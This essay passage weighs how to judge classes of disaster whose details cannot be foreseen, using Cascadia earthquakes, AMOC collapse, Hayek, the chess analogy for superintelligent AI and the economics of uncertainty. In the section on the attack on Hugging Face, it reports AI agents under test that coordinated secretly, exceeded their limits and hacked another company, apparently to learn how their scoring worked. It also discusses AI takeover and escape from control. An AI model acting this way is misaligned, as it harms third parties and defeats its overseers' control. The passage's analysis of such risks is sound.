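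## Can a kind of disaster be known when its details are not?

An official who relies on a planned halt to AI development has to judge whether a disaster would give enough warning, without knowing how any particular disaster would unfold. Seismologists routinely make this kind of assessment when they estimate the risk of earthquakes they cannot individually predict. Their work is a counterexample to the claim in the complexity argument that people cannot assess the risks of a system whose specific outcomes they cannot predict.

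### The next Cascadia earthquake

In the Cascadia Subduction Zone, off the Pacific coast between northern California and Vancouver Island, one plate of the Earth's crust is sliding beneath another. The plates stick along their boundary, a fault about 1,000 km long, and strain builds up until the fault slips. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *Earthquake Probabilities and Hazards in the U.S. Pacific Northwest* (2025), counts at least 19 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more that ruptured most of the fault over about 10,000 years. The last one struck on 26 January 1700. Scientists worked out the date from the rings of trees that died when the coast dropped and seawater flooded it, and from Japanese records of the tsunami.

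Nobody knows the date of the next one. But if earthquakes of about magnitude 9 happen every $\tau=500$ years on average, and are equally likely on any day, the chance of at least one in $t$ years is

$$P=1-e^{-t/\tau},$$

which comes to about 10 per cent for the 50-year life of a typical building. The chance on any single day is about one in 180,000. A forecaster who announced every morning that no great earthquake would happen that day would almost always be right, but an architect would be foolish to design a hospital on his advice.

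The formula assumes that the chance of an earthquake does not depend on the time since the last one. That is probably wrong, since strain accumulates between earthquakes. A second model, which allows for the time since 1700, gives 15 per cent.

Much of the long record comes from mud on the seabed. A large earthquake shakes sediment loose from the continental slope, and it flows down submarine canyons and settles in a layer called a turbidite. Goldfinger, Nelson and colleagues (2012), in *Turbidite Event History*, compared the layers in separate canyons that feed the same channel. Several canyons contained 13 layers above the ash from one ancient eruption, which is hard to explain unless something shook them all at once. The researchers concluded that the whole fault, or nearly all of it, had ruptured 19 or 20 times in 10,000 years. The southern end had also slipped by itself many times, so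 an earthquake struck there about every 240 years.

Other geologists doubt that the mud is so reliable. In *Rethinking turbidite paleoseismology along the Cascadia subduction zone*, Atwater, Carson and colleagues (2014) found differences between the canyons that the comparison was not designed to handle, and noted that the number of layers may depend more on the supply of sediment than on the number of earthquakes. When researchers used an algorithm to match layers from distant sites, it did no better than chance, according to Axios' *Algorithm puts Cascadia earthquake timeline into question* (2024). More recent work off northern California has restored some confidence. According to USGS, it traced layers on the deep ocean floor to landslides at the foot of the slope, away from the canyons, which can also carry sediment from floods.

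Milliner, Oskin and colleagues (2026) estimated the 50-year chance of a full rupture in *Refining Time-Dependent Probabilities of Full-Margin Rupture Along the Cascadia Subduction Zone*. Their estimates differed by up to 6 or 7 percentage points depending on which of three published versions of the earthquake history they used, but the choice of statistical formula made little difference.

If six of the 19 earthquakes turned out to be something else, the average gap would be about 770 years and the chance of a great earthquake within 50 years about 6 per cent. That would be a large error for an insurer, but it would not make the danger unknowable. Schools on the coast would still need to withstand a great earthquake. Drowned forests and tsunami deposits on land also support the record independently of the mud. Some of the supposed magnitude 9 earthquakes may have been several magnitude 8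 earthquakes close together, but each stretch of coast would still have had a great earthquake about every 500 years.

Here the specific outcome is the next rupture, with its date, starting point and exact size. The risk class is any earthquake of magnitude 8 or more on this fault. The class is clearly defined in advance, and the evidence for how often these earthquakes happen does not depend on knowing when or where the next one will start. A class can also be too broad to be useful. An earthquake will almost certainly happen somewhere in the world this year, but knowing this does not help a town planner in Oregon.

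A defender of the complexity argument can accept all of this and reply that earthquakes recur. Cascadia has had 19, while the disasters people argue about most have no such history.

### A current with a disputed threshold

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. A collapse would bring severe cold to northern Europe and drought to the south, and more than halve the land available for growing wheat and maize, according to Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'*. Evidence from the distant past suggests that the circulation has collapsed before, but continuous monitoring began only in 2004.

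Oceanographers nevertheless have a detailed account of how a collapse would happen. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, describe the main steps:

1. Warmer air stops surface water in the far North Atlantic from losing as much heat, so less of it becomes dense enough to mix downwards in winter.
2. Less dense water reaches the deep western edge of the ocean, where it helps to maintain the pressure difference that drives the return flow south.
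3. The return flow weakens, so less warm, salty water comes north to replace it.
4. The northern surface water becomes fresher and therefore lighter, which reduces the mixing further.

In the models that simulate a collapse, deep mixing fails within 20 to 30 years, and the deep circulation takes another few decades to shut down. Reducing warming at that point might come too late.

Scientists disagree about how much warming would start a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC). The usual estimate is 4°C, with a range from 1.4 to 8°C. But van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, argue that there may be no fixed threshold, because the speed of the change matters. They ran the same climate model with carbon dioxide rising at different rates. The circulation survived 5.5°C of warming when carbon dioxide rose by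 0.5 parts per million a year, because the deep ocean had time to adjust along with the surface. At 2.5 parts per million a year, close to today's rate, a collapse began at about 2°C.

The result comes from one model, and the researchers had to add a large amount of fresh water to the simulated Atlantic to correct for the model's biases. With less fresh water, the circulation recovered in a moderate-emissions scenario. The experiment therefore shows that speed can determine whether the current collapses, but not that 2°C is the limit.

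A study by Valentin Portmann and colleagues in April 2026 made the danger look much closer. According to Science News' *The outlook for a climate-regulating ocean current is…not good*, climate models on average predict that the Atlantic circulation will weaken by about 32 per cent by 2100, with a margin of 37 points either way, so the range includes a slight strengthening. Portmann's team gave more weight to the models that best reproduced the Atlantic's measured temperature and saltiness, and estimated a weakening of 51 per cent, with a range of 43 to 59. That estimate assumes only low to moderate emissions, according to ICCI's *AMOC May Weaken by Around 50% This Century with Even “Moderate” Emissions* (2026).

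The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf told Live Science that a current so weak would very likely be on its way to a full shutdown. He now puts the chance of collapse above 50 per cent, after years in which the estimate was nearer 5, according to *Κλιματικός συναγερμός* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. In its 2021 report, by contrast, the IPCC had medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100. Laura Jackson of Britain's Met Office considers it an open question which projections are most likely. Her caution is reasonable. According to climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026), a different team had also selected models by their fit to ocean observations a year earlier, and got the opposite result, with the best fit coming from models that showed less weakening.

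Researchers disagree even about the direction of the models' error. They long suspected that the models made the circulation too stable. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks ask whether some recent models make it too unstable, since those models also react too strongly to greenhouse gases. Instruments at 26 degrees north measured no significant decline in the circulation between 2005 and 2023, but *Meridionally consistent decline in the observed western boundary contribution* (2026) reports a decline in part of it, measured by four groups of moored instruments between the Caribbean and Nova Scotia.

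Scientists cannot assess this class of risk as well as they can assess Cascadia, but they know what process would cause a collapse and roughly what makes one more likely. They cannot agree on a probability for this century, and they know too little for an insurer to set a premium. Their knowledge still justifies more instruments in the North Atlantic, and it gives a reason to slow the rise in carbon dioxide even if the threshold is unknown.

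### Hayek's pattern predictions

In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that when a system has very many interacting parts, nobody can collect enough facts to predict particular events. People can still make what he called pattern predictions, which describe the kinds of events to expect under certain conditions. An example is a forecast that July will be warm, without a forecast of its individual storms.

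One of Hayek's examples was evolution by natural selection. Biologists cannot use the theory to predict which species will exist in a million years, but it rules out a great deal, such as horses suddenly giving birth to winged foals. Another example, from economics, was that a government cannot hold its exchange rate fixed and also control prices at home by changing the amount of money in circulation. Economists can know this without being able to forecast either prices or the exchange rate.

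In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek compared the economist to a spectator at a ball game between evenly matched players. The spectator cannot predict the score, because it depends on each player's attention, muscles and lungs at every moment. But if he knows the rules of various games, he can soon tell which one they are playing and what kinds of action to expect.

Hayek accepted that pattern predictions are harder to refute than predictions of a specific date, because they allow many different outcomes. They also do not usually include a frequency. For example, natural selection leads biologists to expect bacteria to evolve resistance to a widely used antibiotic, but they need other evidence to estimate how soon.

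Cowen draws the opposite lesson from Hayek. In his essay recommending radical agnosticism about AI, he writes that a person's "inner Hayekian" should eventually pull them away from worrying about extinction. He has in mind arguments with nine parts and eight new concepts. Hayek would probably have distrusted those too, since an argument that needs nine separate claims to be true is close to predicting a specific outcome. Hayek also thought that governments do harm when they act as if they had detailed knowledge that nobody can have, which counts against ambitious plans to steer a technology.

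But Hayek thought that complexity makes some kinds of event harder to foresee than others. Cowen himself makes a pattern prediction when he expects society to make countless helpful adjustments that nobody can picture in advance. He has evidence for it, because markets and institutions have often adapted this way. The people he criticises predict a different pattern, in which the adjustments come too slowly or fail. Hayek's distinction allows both predictions, and choosing between them requires evidence about AI and institutions.

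### Losing to a chess engine

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the path to it. Someone who plays chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can predict that they will lose but not which moves Stockfish will make. If they could predict its moves, they would play as well as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would likewise lose a conflict with a superintelligent AI system, by means that nobody can specify beforehand.

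Chess ratings make the first half of the comparison exact. Under the usual formula, a player with a rating $d$ points above an opponent's can expect to score

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. The best programs have ratings very roughly 800 points above the best human's, which gives an expected score of 99 per cent. A club player 2,000 points below the program could expect about one point from 100,000 games. These predictions require no knowledge of any move.

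However, they do require a lot of other knowledge. Chess has fixed rules that both sides know, and each side starts with the same pieces and wants the other to lose. The ratings come from millions of recorded games. Nobody has a record of conflicts between humanity and superintelligent AI, or knows all the moves that either side could make. Starting positions also matter. A good player can beat a far stronger one who begins without a queen or rooks, and humans would begin with control of the power stations, factories and armies.

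Yudkowsky and Soares respond that unknown rules favour whichever side understands them better. Their example is the Aztecs, who could not have guessed what Spanish guns would do. The example shows that a weaker side may not recognise the danger in time, but it is a poor match for the chess comparison. Superior technology alone does not explain the Spanish victory, because the Spaniards also had many thousands of local allies and smallpox killed a large part of the population they were fighting.

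Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will surpass people at most important tasks by as much as it has in chess. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that the program AlphaZero became the world's best chess player within hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Extra ability also hardly helps with some tasks because they involve so much chance, such as forecasting elections, which they think trained people already do nearly as well as possible.

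In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars have progressed slowly because current programs need so much data, not because of a law of nature. It also sees no reason why the limit on forecasting should be exactly the level of the best human forecasters, just as the fastest human running at 25 miles an hour doesn't mean that nothing can go faster.

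Both replies are good, but they show only that a large advantage is possible. A superintelligent system could not guess fair coin tosses any better than a person could. How easily it could overpower people depends on how much a real conflict resembles chess rather than coin tossing, and no one has measured that.

Even if the chess comparison is sound, it supports only the last stage of the argument, that people would lose to a much more capable opponent determined to defeat them. It gives no evidence that anyone will build a system that capable, or that the system's aims would conflict with human survival. A sceptic can therefore accept the comparison and still put the chance of extinction very low.

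### Risks that may be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor call dangers of this sort speculative risks, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2 per cent came from imprecise measurements of its orbit. More observations resolved the question.

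They contrast this with nuclear war. If an analyst puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent, most of the uncertainty is about decisions and accidents that have not happened yet, so more observations would not remove much of it. Nuclear war is therefore not a speculative risk on this definition. The asteroid was one, and they also class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions on a disastrous scale, as a speculative risk.

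Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that the best-known scenario, in which an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do so, depends on doubtful assumptions. They say companies would test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If a robot broke traffic laws or stole because someone had asked it to fetch paperclips quickly, companies would never trust it with larger tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a system might behave well in tests and badly later, and that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard this as an engineering problem.

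The first of the AI Futures Project's two objections is that the distinction is incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 below 16 per cent and another quarter put it above 40. Unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could settle much of the question. And someone who knew the future completely would put the probability of nuclear war at either zero or 100 per cent, and would do the same for an AI catastrophe.

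This argument is only partly convincing. People can agree that a risk is real while disagreeing widely about its size. Nuclear war is such a risk because the weapons exist and the United States has used them, but no AI system able to overpower humanity is known to exist.

A better objection is that the asteroid resembles AI less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. YR4 already had an orbit, and astronomers only had to measure it. The AI systems that people fear do not exist yet, and their behavior will depend partly on what companies decide to build and how carefully they test it. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, research cannot remove uncertainty about decisions that nobody has made yet. The risk from AI therefore involves both uncertainty that research can remove and uncertainty that it cannot, and showing that today's methods are safe would not show that the true risk is zero.

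The second objection is that neglecting speculative risks would be a mistake even if the category made sense. The AI Futures Project recalls a column Cowen wrote on 3 March 2020 about two ways of thinking about Covid. One group extrapolated from the rapid spread in Wuhan. The other thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world rarely changes so fast, even if they could not say what would stop the virus. Cowen leaned towards the first group, which turned out to be right.

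The essay admits that this is one favourable example and mentions a false alarm, the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. Worry about Covid was also much better founded than the word "speculative" suggests, since doctors could see how the disease spread and historians could describe earlier pandemics. The objection is also slightly unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who never explicitly tell governments to ignore speculative risks. They want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty, which is how astronomers treated YR4. That approach works if the research gives an answer before the danger arrives. Astronomers had seven years, but there might be no clear proof that an AI system can permanently escape control until one has done so.

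### What supports a claim about a class

Asking what evidence a claim rests on is more useful than calling it "speculative". Three kinds of evidence can support a claim about a type of disaster whose details nobody can foresee, though each can mislead.

A mechanism is a known process that leads to a particular kind of disaster from many starting points. Examples are strain on a locked fault and the loss of salty water in the North Atlantic. A real mechanism may still be too weak to cause a disaster, or other processes may counteract it, as they did when van Westen and colleagues raised carbon dioxide slowly.

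Records of smaller events can sometimes show how often large ones happen. Around Puget Sound in Washington State, instruments recorded 20 shallow earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more between 1960 and 2024, or about one every three years. In the western United States, earthquakes become about six times rarer ($10^{0.8}$) with each one-unit increase in magnitude. A 2.5-unit increase therefore makes them 100 times rarer, which suggests an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 or more around Puget Sound roughly every 300 years. USGS calculates 280 years by this method. Geological traces of ancient earthquakes give 265 years, so the extrapolation works well there.

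The same method of extrapolating from smaller earthquakes would fail badly on the Cascadia fault itself. Instruments have recorded very few small or moderate earthquakes there, so the fault would appear nearly harmless. A lack of minor accidents is reassuring only if the same process produces both minor and major ones.

The last kind of evidence is a constraint that holds however events unfold. If a reservoir loses more water each year than it receives, an engineer can know that it will run dry without forecasting which months will be wet. Constraints are the strongest evidence for a claim about a kind of disaster because they make the details irrelevant, but they are also the rarest, and people easily mistake a strong tendency for a constraint.

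| Claim | Mechanism | Earlier or smaller cases | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascadia will have another great earthquake | Strain on a locked fault | At least 19 | Strain cannot build up for ever |
| The Atlantic circulation could collapse | Less mixing, less salt | Collapses in the distant past | None known |
| AI agents will exceed their authority | Training rewards results that can differ from what developers want | Several, including one in July 2026 | None known |
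| AI could kill everyone | Proposed but untested | None | None known |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The mechanism behind the third claim is well documented. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding them for a measurable result, which may not be exactly what the developers want. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a program trained to race boats that learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets, because that scored more points than finishing the race.

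Something similar happened on a much larger scale in July 2026, when agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, both published reports in August. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

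The incident is strong evidence that capable agents sometimes act outside the limits their developers set, and that many of them can do so together. People could foresee that kind of behaviour without predicting this attack. The incident also counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reply. They expect tests to expose dangerous systems before companies rely on them, and this test did expose one, but another company suffered the damage. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so a plan that depended on stopping an AI system within hours would have failed.

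The incident does not show that extinction is possible. The agents attacked computers, nobody died, and OpenAI contained them once it knew what had happened. Their assigned task was hacking, so breaking into a system used the skills under test, although it went beyond their instructions. There is no evidence that they were pursuing any aim larger than a better score.

Seismologists at Puget Sound can extrapolate from small earthquakes to large ones because they know how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they grow larger. An analyst cannot do the same with small AI incidents, because no one has established a similar relationship between incidents that destroy a week of a company's work and ones that kill many people, let alone everybody. The larger disasters might follow from the same process once AI systems become more capable. They might equally require something that no small incident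 involves, such as a system that could keep its own power supply and computers running while people tried to destroy them.

The proposed mechanism for extinction is that an AI system with almost any goal can pursue it better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. This is plausible as a general tendency and does not depend on the details of any one scenario. But researchers have only tested parts of it, in systems far too weak to threaten humanity. The chess comparison would supply a constraint if a superintelligent opponent won on every path, but Yudkowsky and Soares have not established that. There is also no known constraint that guarantees people will always be able to regain control of a system they have built.

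A defender of the complexity argument can therefore still deny that anyone has a reliable probability for extinction by AI, but can much less easily claim that nothing is known about the dangers that would have to come first. If AI agents exceed their authority because of how developers train them, officials can count how often this happens, check whether the rate rises with the agents' abilities, and measure how long companies take to notice.

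## Does more uncertainty call for more caution or less?

Officials can learn a good deal about a kind of disaster and still have no reliable probability for it. The last step of the complexity argument is that costly action is then unwarranted. David Murray, then chair of Australia's national investment fund, the Future Fund, took this view of climate change in a 2011 television interview, saying that without certainty "we shouldn't take actions which have a high severity the other way" (The Conversation, 2014). Economists have argued against this view on the grounds that uncertainty increases the expected harm, but some of their arguments partly support Murray.

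### Warming squared

Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, showed that greater uncertainty about climate sensitivity raises the expected damage if the damage curve is convex, meaning that each extra degree of warming does more harm than the one before.

Suppose that damage, in arbitrary units, equals the square of the warming in degrees. If warming is certain to be 3°C, the damage is 9. If 2°C and 4°C are equally likely, the damage will be either 4 or 16, which averages 10. If the two equally likely outcomes are 1.5°C and 4.5°C, the average is 11.25. Average warming is 3°C in all three cases, but average damage rises with the uncertainty because the high outcome adds more harm than the low outcome avoids.

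The results are the same for any distribution with the same average and standard deviation (a measure of spread, written $\sigma$), because

$$E[T^2]=(E[T])^2+\sigma^2.$$

If damage equals the square of warming, average damage is the square of average warming plus the variance. With average warming of 3°C, a standard deviation of 1°C gives average damage of $9+1=10$, and one of 1.5°C gives $9+2.25=11.25$. For any convex damage curve $d$, average damage is at least as high as the damage from average warming (Jensen's inequality, $E[d(T)]\geq d(E[T])$).

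Lewandowsky and his team also ran simulations in which average sensitivity stayed at 3°C while the standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 2.5. The chance of more than 5°C of warming rose from 0.06 to 14.5 per cent. The chance of less than 2°C also rose, to over 40 per cent, but average damage still increased from about 9.3 to 14.8 because the few very hot outcomes did so much harm.

Uncertainty has a similar effect on the height of sea walls, for a different reason. Each extra bit of height cuts the frequency of floods by a constant factor. If the sea will rise by $\mu$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a bell-shaped distribution, the extra height that keeps the expected number of floods unchanged is

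$$h=\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ describes how quickly floods become rarer with height. With $\mu=0.5$ metres, $\sigma=0.36$ and $\lambda$ around 0.13, the wall has to rise by a full metre, as Lewandowsky and colleagues also found. A town that builds for the average rise will flood more often than before. However, the formula gives the height that holds the risk steady, and a town might find it cheaper to accept more floods or move some houses inland.

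### What the result assumes

The damage result depends on several conditions:

1. The average forecast stays the same as the spread grows.
2. Damage rises ever faster across the whole range of possible warming.
3. The decision-maker cares about average damage.
4. Emissions continue unchecked, so the calculation leaves out what a policy would cost or achieve.

New evidence often breaks the first condition. In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom of its likely range for climate sensitivity from 2 to 1.5°C and left the top at 4.5°C. *Uncertainty as knowledge* (Lewandowsky, Ballard and Pancost, 2015) describes an analysis in which Freeman and colleagues found that this apparently good news raises the expected risk under many reasonable assumptions, though not all. If the two ends of the range are the only possible values and are equally likely, and damage is the square of warming, expected damage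 falls from about 12.1 to 11.25, because average warming falls too.

The second condition is plausible for the world economy but can fail for a particular place or species. If a coral reef is sure to die at 3°C, uncertainty about the warming can only improve its chances, because further warming cannot make the damage worse.

Leaving out the policy matters because the effect of uncertainty depends on how the policy reduces warming. Suppose damage is measured as the square of warming, and a measure lowers warming by exactly 1°C whatever the sensitivity. It then avoids 5 units of damage on average, whether the standard deviation is 0, 1 or 1.5. If it instead removes a third of the warming, the avoided damage rises from 5 to 5.6 and then 6.25. Cutting emissions is more like removing a share of the warming, because each tonne of carbon dioxide does more harm if sensitivity is high. Uncertainty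 therefore strengthens the case for cutting emissions, but by at most a quarter in this example.

Lewandowsky and his co-authors extend their conclusion to disagreement among experts, but this part is less convincing. They observe that if the average estimate of the chance of passing a temperature limit stays the same, more disagreement makes it more likely that the true chance is very high. But it also makes it more likely that the true chance is very low. An official who trusts two experts equally should put the chance at 20 per cent whether both say 20 or one says 5 and the other 35, unless she dislikes unknown odds, as most of Ellsberg's players did. In an application to real experts, adding copies of one who was confident that climate sensitivity was low usually made an intolerable risk look more likely. It is strange for reassuring testimony to have this effect, which suggests that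 the method wrongly counts disagreement as danger.

*Scientists unmask the climate uncertainty monster* (2014) draws a very strong conclusion: "we can never say that there is too much uncertainty for us to act." The arithmetic does show that uncertainty is no reason to expect less damage. But a measure that costs 7 units and saves 6.25 is still not worth taking, and general uncertainty doesn't show which measures cost less than they save.

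### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the effect of uncertainty could have no upper limit. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called this result the dismal theorem. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. Extra income is worth more to people who have less. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to $C^{-\eta}$, where $C$ is consumption and $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. If $\eta$ is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people who have lost 90 per cent of their consumption.
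2. Nobody knows how widely future consumption could vary, so forecasters have to estimate its spread from limited data.
3. They must allow for every spread that fits the data, including some very large ones. Averaging thin-tailed bell curves of many different widths produces a curve with a fat tail.
4. Far out in that tail, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability falls, so the average of the two multiplied together is infinite.

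Only the third step depends on ignorance. Suppose forecasters know the average of a quantity that follows a bell curve but have to estimate its spread from nine past observations. If their estimate were exactly right, a result more than five standard deviations below the average would have a chance of about one in 3.5 million. Once they allow for error in the estimate, the chance rises to about one in 2,700. Doubt about the mixture in Ellsberg's unknown urn made ten reds in a row more likely in the same way.

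In the fourth step, Weitzman works with $y$, the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's. The average value of an extra unit of future consumption is

$$E[M]=\beta\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-\eta y}f(y)\,dy,$$

where $\beta$ allows for people's impatience and $f(y)$ is the probability density. As $y$ becomes very negative, $e^{-\eta y}$ grows exponentially. The density shrinks only like $|y|^{-(n+k)}$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ reflects what people knew beforehand. More data make the tail thinner, but an exponential outgrows any fixed power in the end. If forecasters knew the spread exactly, the density would shrink fast enough to keep the average finite.

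Read literally, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly everything it has to secure a little more consumption for the future. Weitzman did not recommend that. He assumed that consumption could not fall below a floor, which he set according to how much people would pay to avoid a small risk to civilisation. If he valued civilisation, per person, at 100 times a year's consumption, the floor was 1 per cent of today's level; at 1,000 times, it was 0.1 per cent. The average is then finite but may be enormous, and it depends heavily on the value placed on civilisation, which nobody knows how to measure.

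His evidence that the climate has such a tail was rough, as he stressed. He drew on 22 studies for a 5 per cent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C, which corresponds to an $f$ of about 0.83 in the feedback formula $1.2/(1-f)$. He then added 0.067 to $f$ for carbon that warming might release from thawing soils, which raised the 7°C to about 11.5°C. He settled on a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. Those figures now look too high, since the IPCC's later "very likely" range for sensitivity is 2 to 5°C. However, that range does not include the slow release of carbon from soils.

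### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In his fuller critique, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he first objected to the assumption that the value of an extra dollar becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. On that assumption, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit, even one in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. This is the problem of Pascal's mugging again, but real societies accept tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

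Nordhaus also tested whether economic disasters have a tail fat enough to make the average infinite. If the chance of losing consumption on a given scale follows a power law with exponent $k$, the average stays finite as long as $\eta<k+1$. He examined declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was about 4.2 for disasters in general and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 per cent. Even with the lower exponent, the average would be infinite only if $\eta$ were above about 3.4, and Weitzman used 2.

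That is evidence against an infinite expected loss, but it comes from disasters that struck one country while most of the world kept functioning. A ruined country can receive food and loans from abroad, and its people can leave, but nobody could rescue the whole world this way. The most extreme part of the record also comes from a single case, Liberia.

Nordhaus noticed a more damaging problem, which is that the theorem does not include the effects of any policy. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, the harm they could do would have no bearing on how much to spend on deflection. To reach a conclusion about emissions, an economist has to show that cutting them makes the worst outcomes less likely, and by how much. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions plausibly does make them less likely, but the theorem can't be used to calculate by how much.

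In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) kept the fat tail and limited the value of an extra dollar instead. He compared two distributions of warming by the end of the century. Both give about a 10 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C, but the chance of at least 10°C is 0.7 per cent in the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1 per cent in the fat-tailed one. In his simple model, warming of $T$ degrees divides consumption by $1+T$, so 10°C would destroy 91 per cent of it.

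The table applies his model with $\eta=2$ and assumes that an extra dollar stops gaining value once warming passes a certain point. With no warming, an extra dollar has a value of 1.

| Value stops rising at | Average value, thin tail | Average value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 7°C | 11.8 | 10.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 30°C | 13.0 | 27.6 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

If the value stops rising at 7°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention than the fat-tailed one, because it gives more probability to warming of 2 to 4.5°C and very extreme temperatures no longer count for much more than bad ones. So a fat tail does not automatically strengthen the case for cutting emissions.

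The table also supports Weitzman's answer. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman agreed that capping the loss removes the infinity, but argued that the result then depends on where the cap is set. Raising it from 7 to 30°C hardly changes the thin-tailed figure but nearly triples the fat-tailed one. Economists have no data for choosing the cap, and they do not even agree on the damage from 10°C of warming. According to Pindyck, that much warming would reduce output by 19 per cent in Nordhaus's model, about a fifth of the loss in Weitzman's.

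Weitzman added that a policymaker who cannot decide between two equally credible experts should lean towards the one who believes in fat tails. A homeowner would not toss a coin if one adviser recommended fire insurance and another thought it unnecessary. This is good advice when insurance is cheap compared with the house. Weitzman thought fat tails clearly favoured deeper emission cuts than the usual economic models imply, but he conceded that his theory does not show how much deeper the cuts should be or how much society should pay for this insurance.

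### The case for waiting

Murray's conclusion has better support in the economics of investment. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as developing a wild area, and showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own if people will know more later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can postpone an investment holds an option, and it gives up that option when it spends money it cannot recover.

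Suppose a government can build a flood barrier for $10 billion, and the barrier is equally likely to prevent $30 billion of damage or none. Building now would prevent $15 billion of damage on average, for an average net gain of $5 billion. If the government can wait until scientists find out which case is true, and loses nothing by the delay, it will build only if the barrier would prevent the damage. It then has an even chance of a $20 billion net gain, which averages $10 billion, so waiting is worth an extra $5 billion.

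Now suppose the barrier will prevent either $10 billion or $20 billion of damage. The average is still $15 billion, but waiting gains nothing, because the barrier covers its cost in both cases. A wider spread around the same average makes waiting more attractive here, whereas in Lewandowsky's calculation it made the danger look worse. The two results are compatible, because Lewandowsky's calculation concerns how much harm to expect and the barrier example concerns when to spend money on preventing it.

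Delay usually has a cost, though. If a share $x$ of the damage happens while the government waits, it loses $15x$ billion on average. If research has a probability $q$ of giving a clear answer in that time, it saves $5q$ billion on average by avoiding a useless barrier. Waiting is better if

$$5q>15x,\quad\text{or}\quad q>3x.$$

(This holds for $x$ up to one third. Beyond that, a government that had learned nothing would no longer build.) If a tenth of the damage happens during the delay, the government needs more than a 30 per cent chance of an answer. If a quarter happens, it needs more than 75 per cent. These figures are specific to this example, but any decision to wait depends on how likely the government is to learn something useful and how much harm happens in the meantime.

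### Two things that cannot be undone

Irreversible harm also creates an option value in favor of protection. A wetland destroyed by a flood may be as hard to recover as the money spent on a barrier, so protecting the wetland keeps a choice open. Pindyck points out that climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. People who insulate homes or redesign cars cannot get the money back, and nobody can quickly take carbon dioxide back out of the air.

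About 70 per cent of the carbon dioxide that people emit remains in the atmosphere after 10 years, 35 per cent after a century and 20 per cent after 1,000 years, according to estimates that Weitzman cites. He says waiting to learn more could be sensible for pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, which disappear soon after emissions stop. But if scientists discovered in 2060 that climate sensitivity was very high, ending emissions immediately would leave most of the accumulated carbon dioxide in place.

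Nordhaus was more hopeful that societies could correct their course once they knew more. Weitzman called that closer to an article of faith than a scientific argument, but he admitted that nobody had properly modelled how fast people would learn. He also allowed one possible exception, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it, though he thought this carried extreme risks of its own.

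The record so far supports Weitzman. The likely range for climate sensitivity was as wide in 2013 as in 1979 and narrowed substantially only in 2020, by which time atmospheric carbon dioxide had risen from about 337 to 414 parts per million. A government that had waited for a better estimate would have waited four decades. Acting early also commits a government to less spending than it seems to, because emission cuts happen in stages. If the government learns that the danger is small, it can stop paying for new cuts, and most of the equipment it has already bought would have worn out within a few decades anyway.

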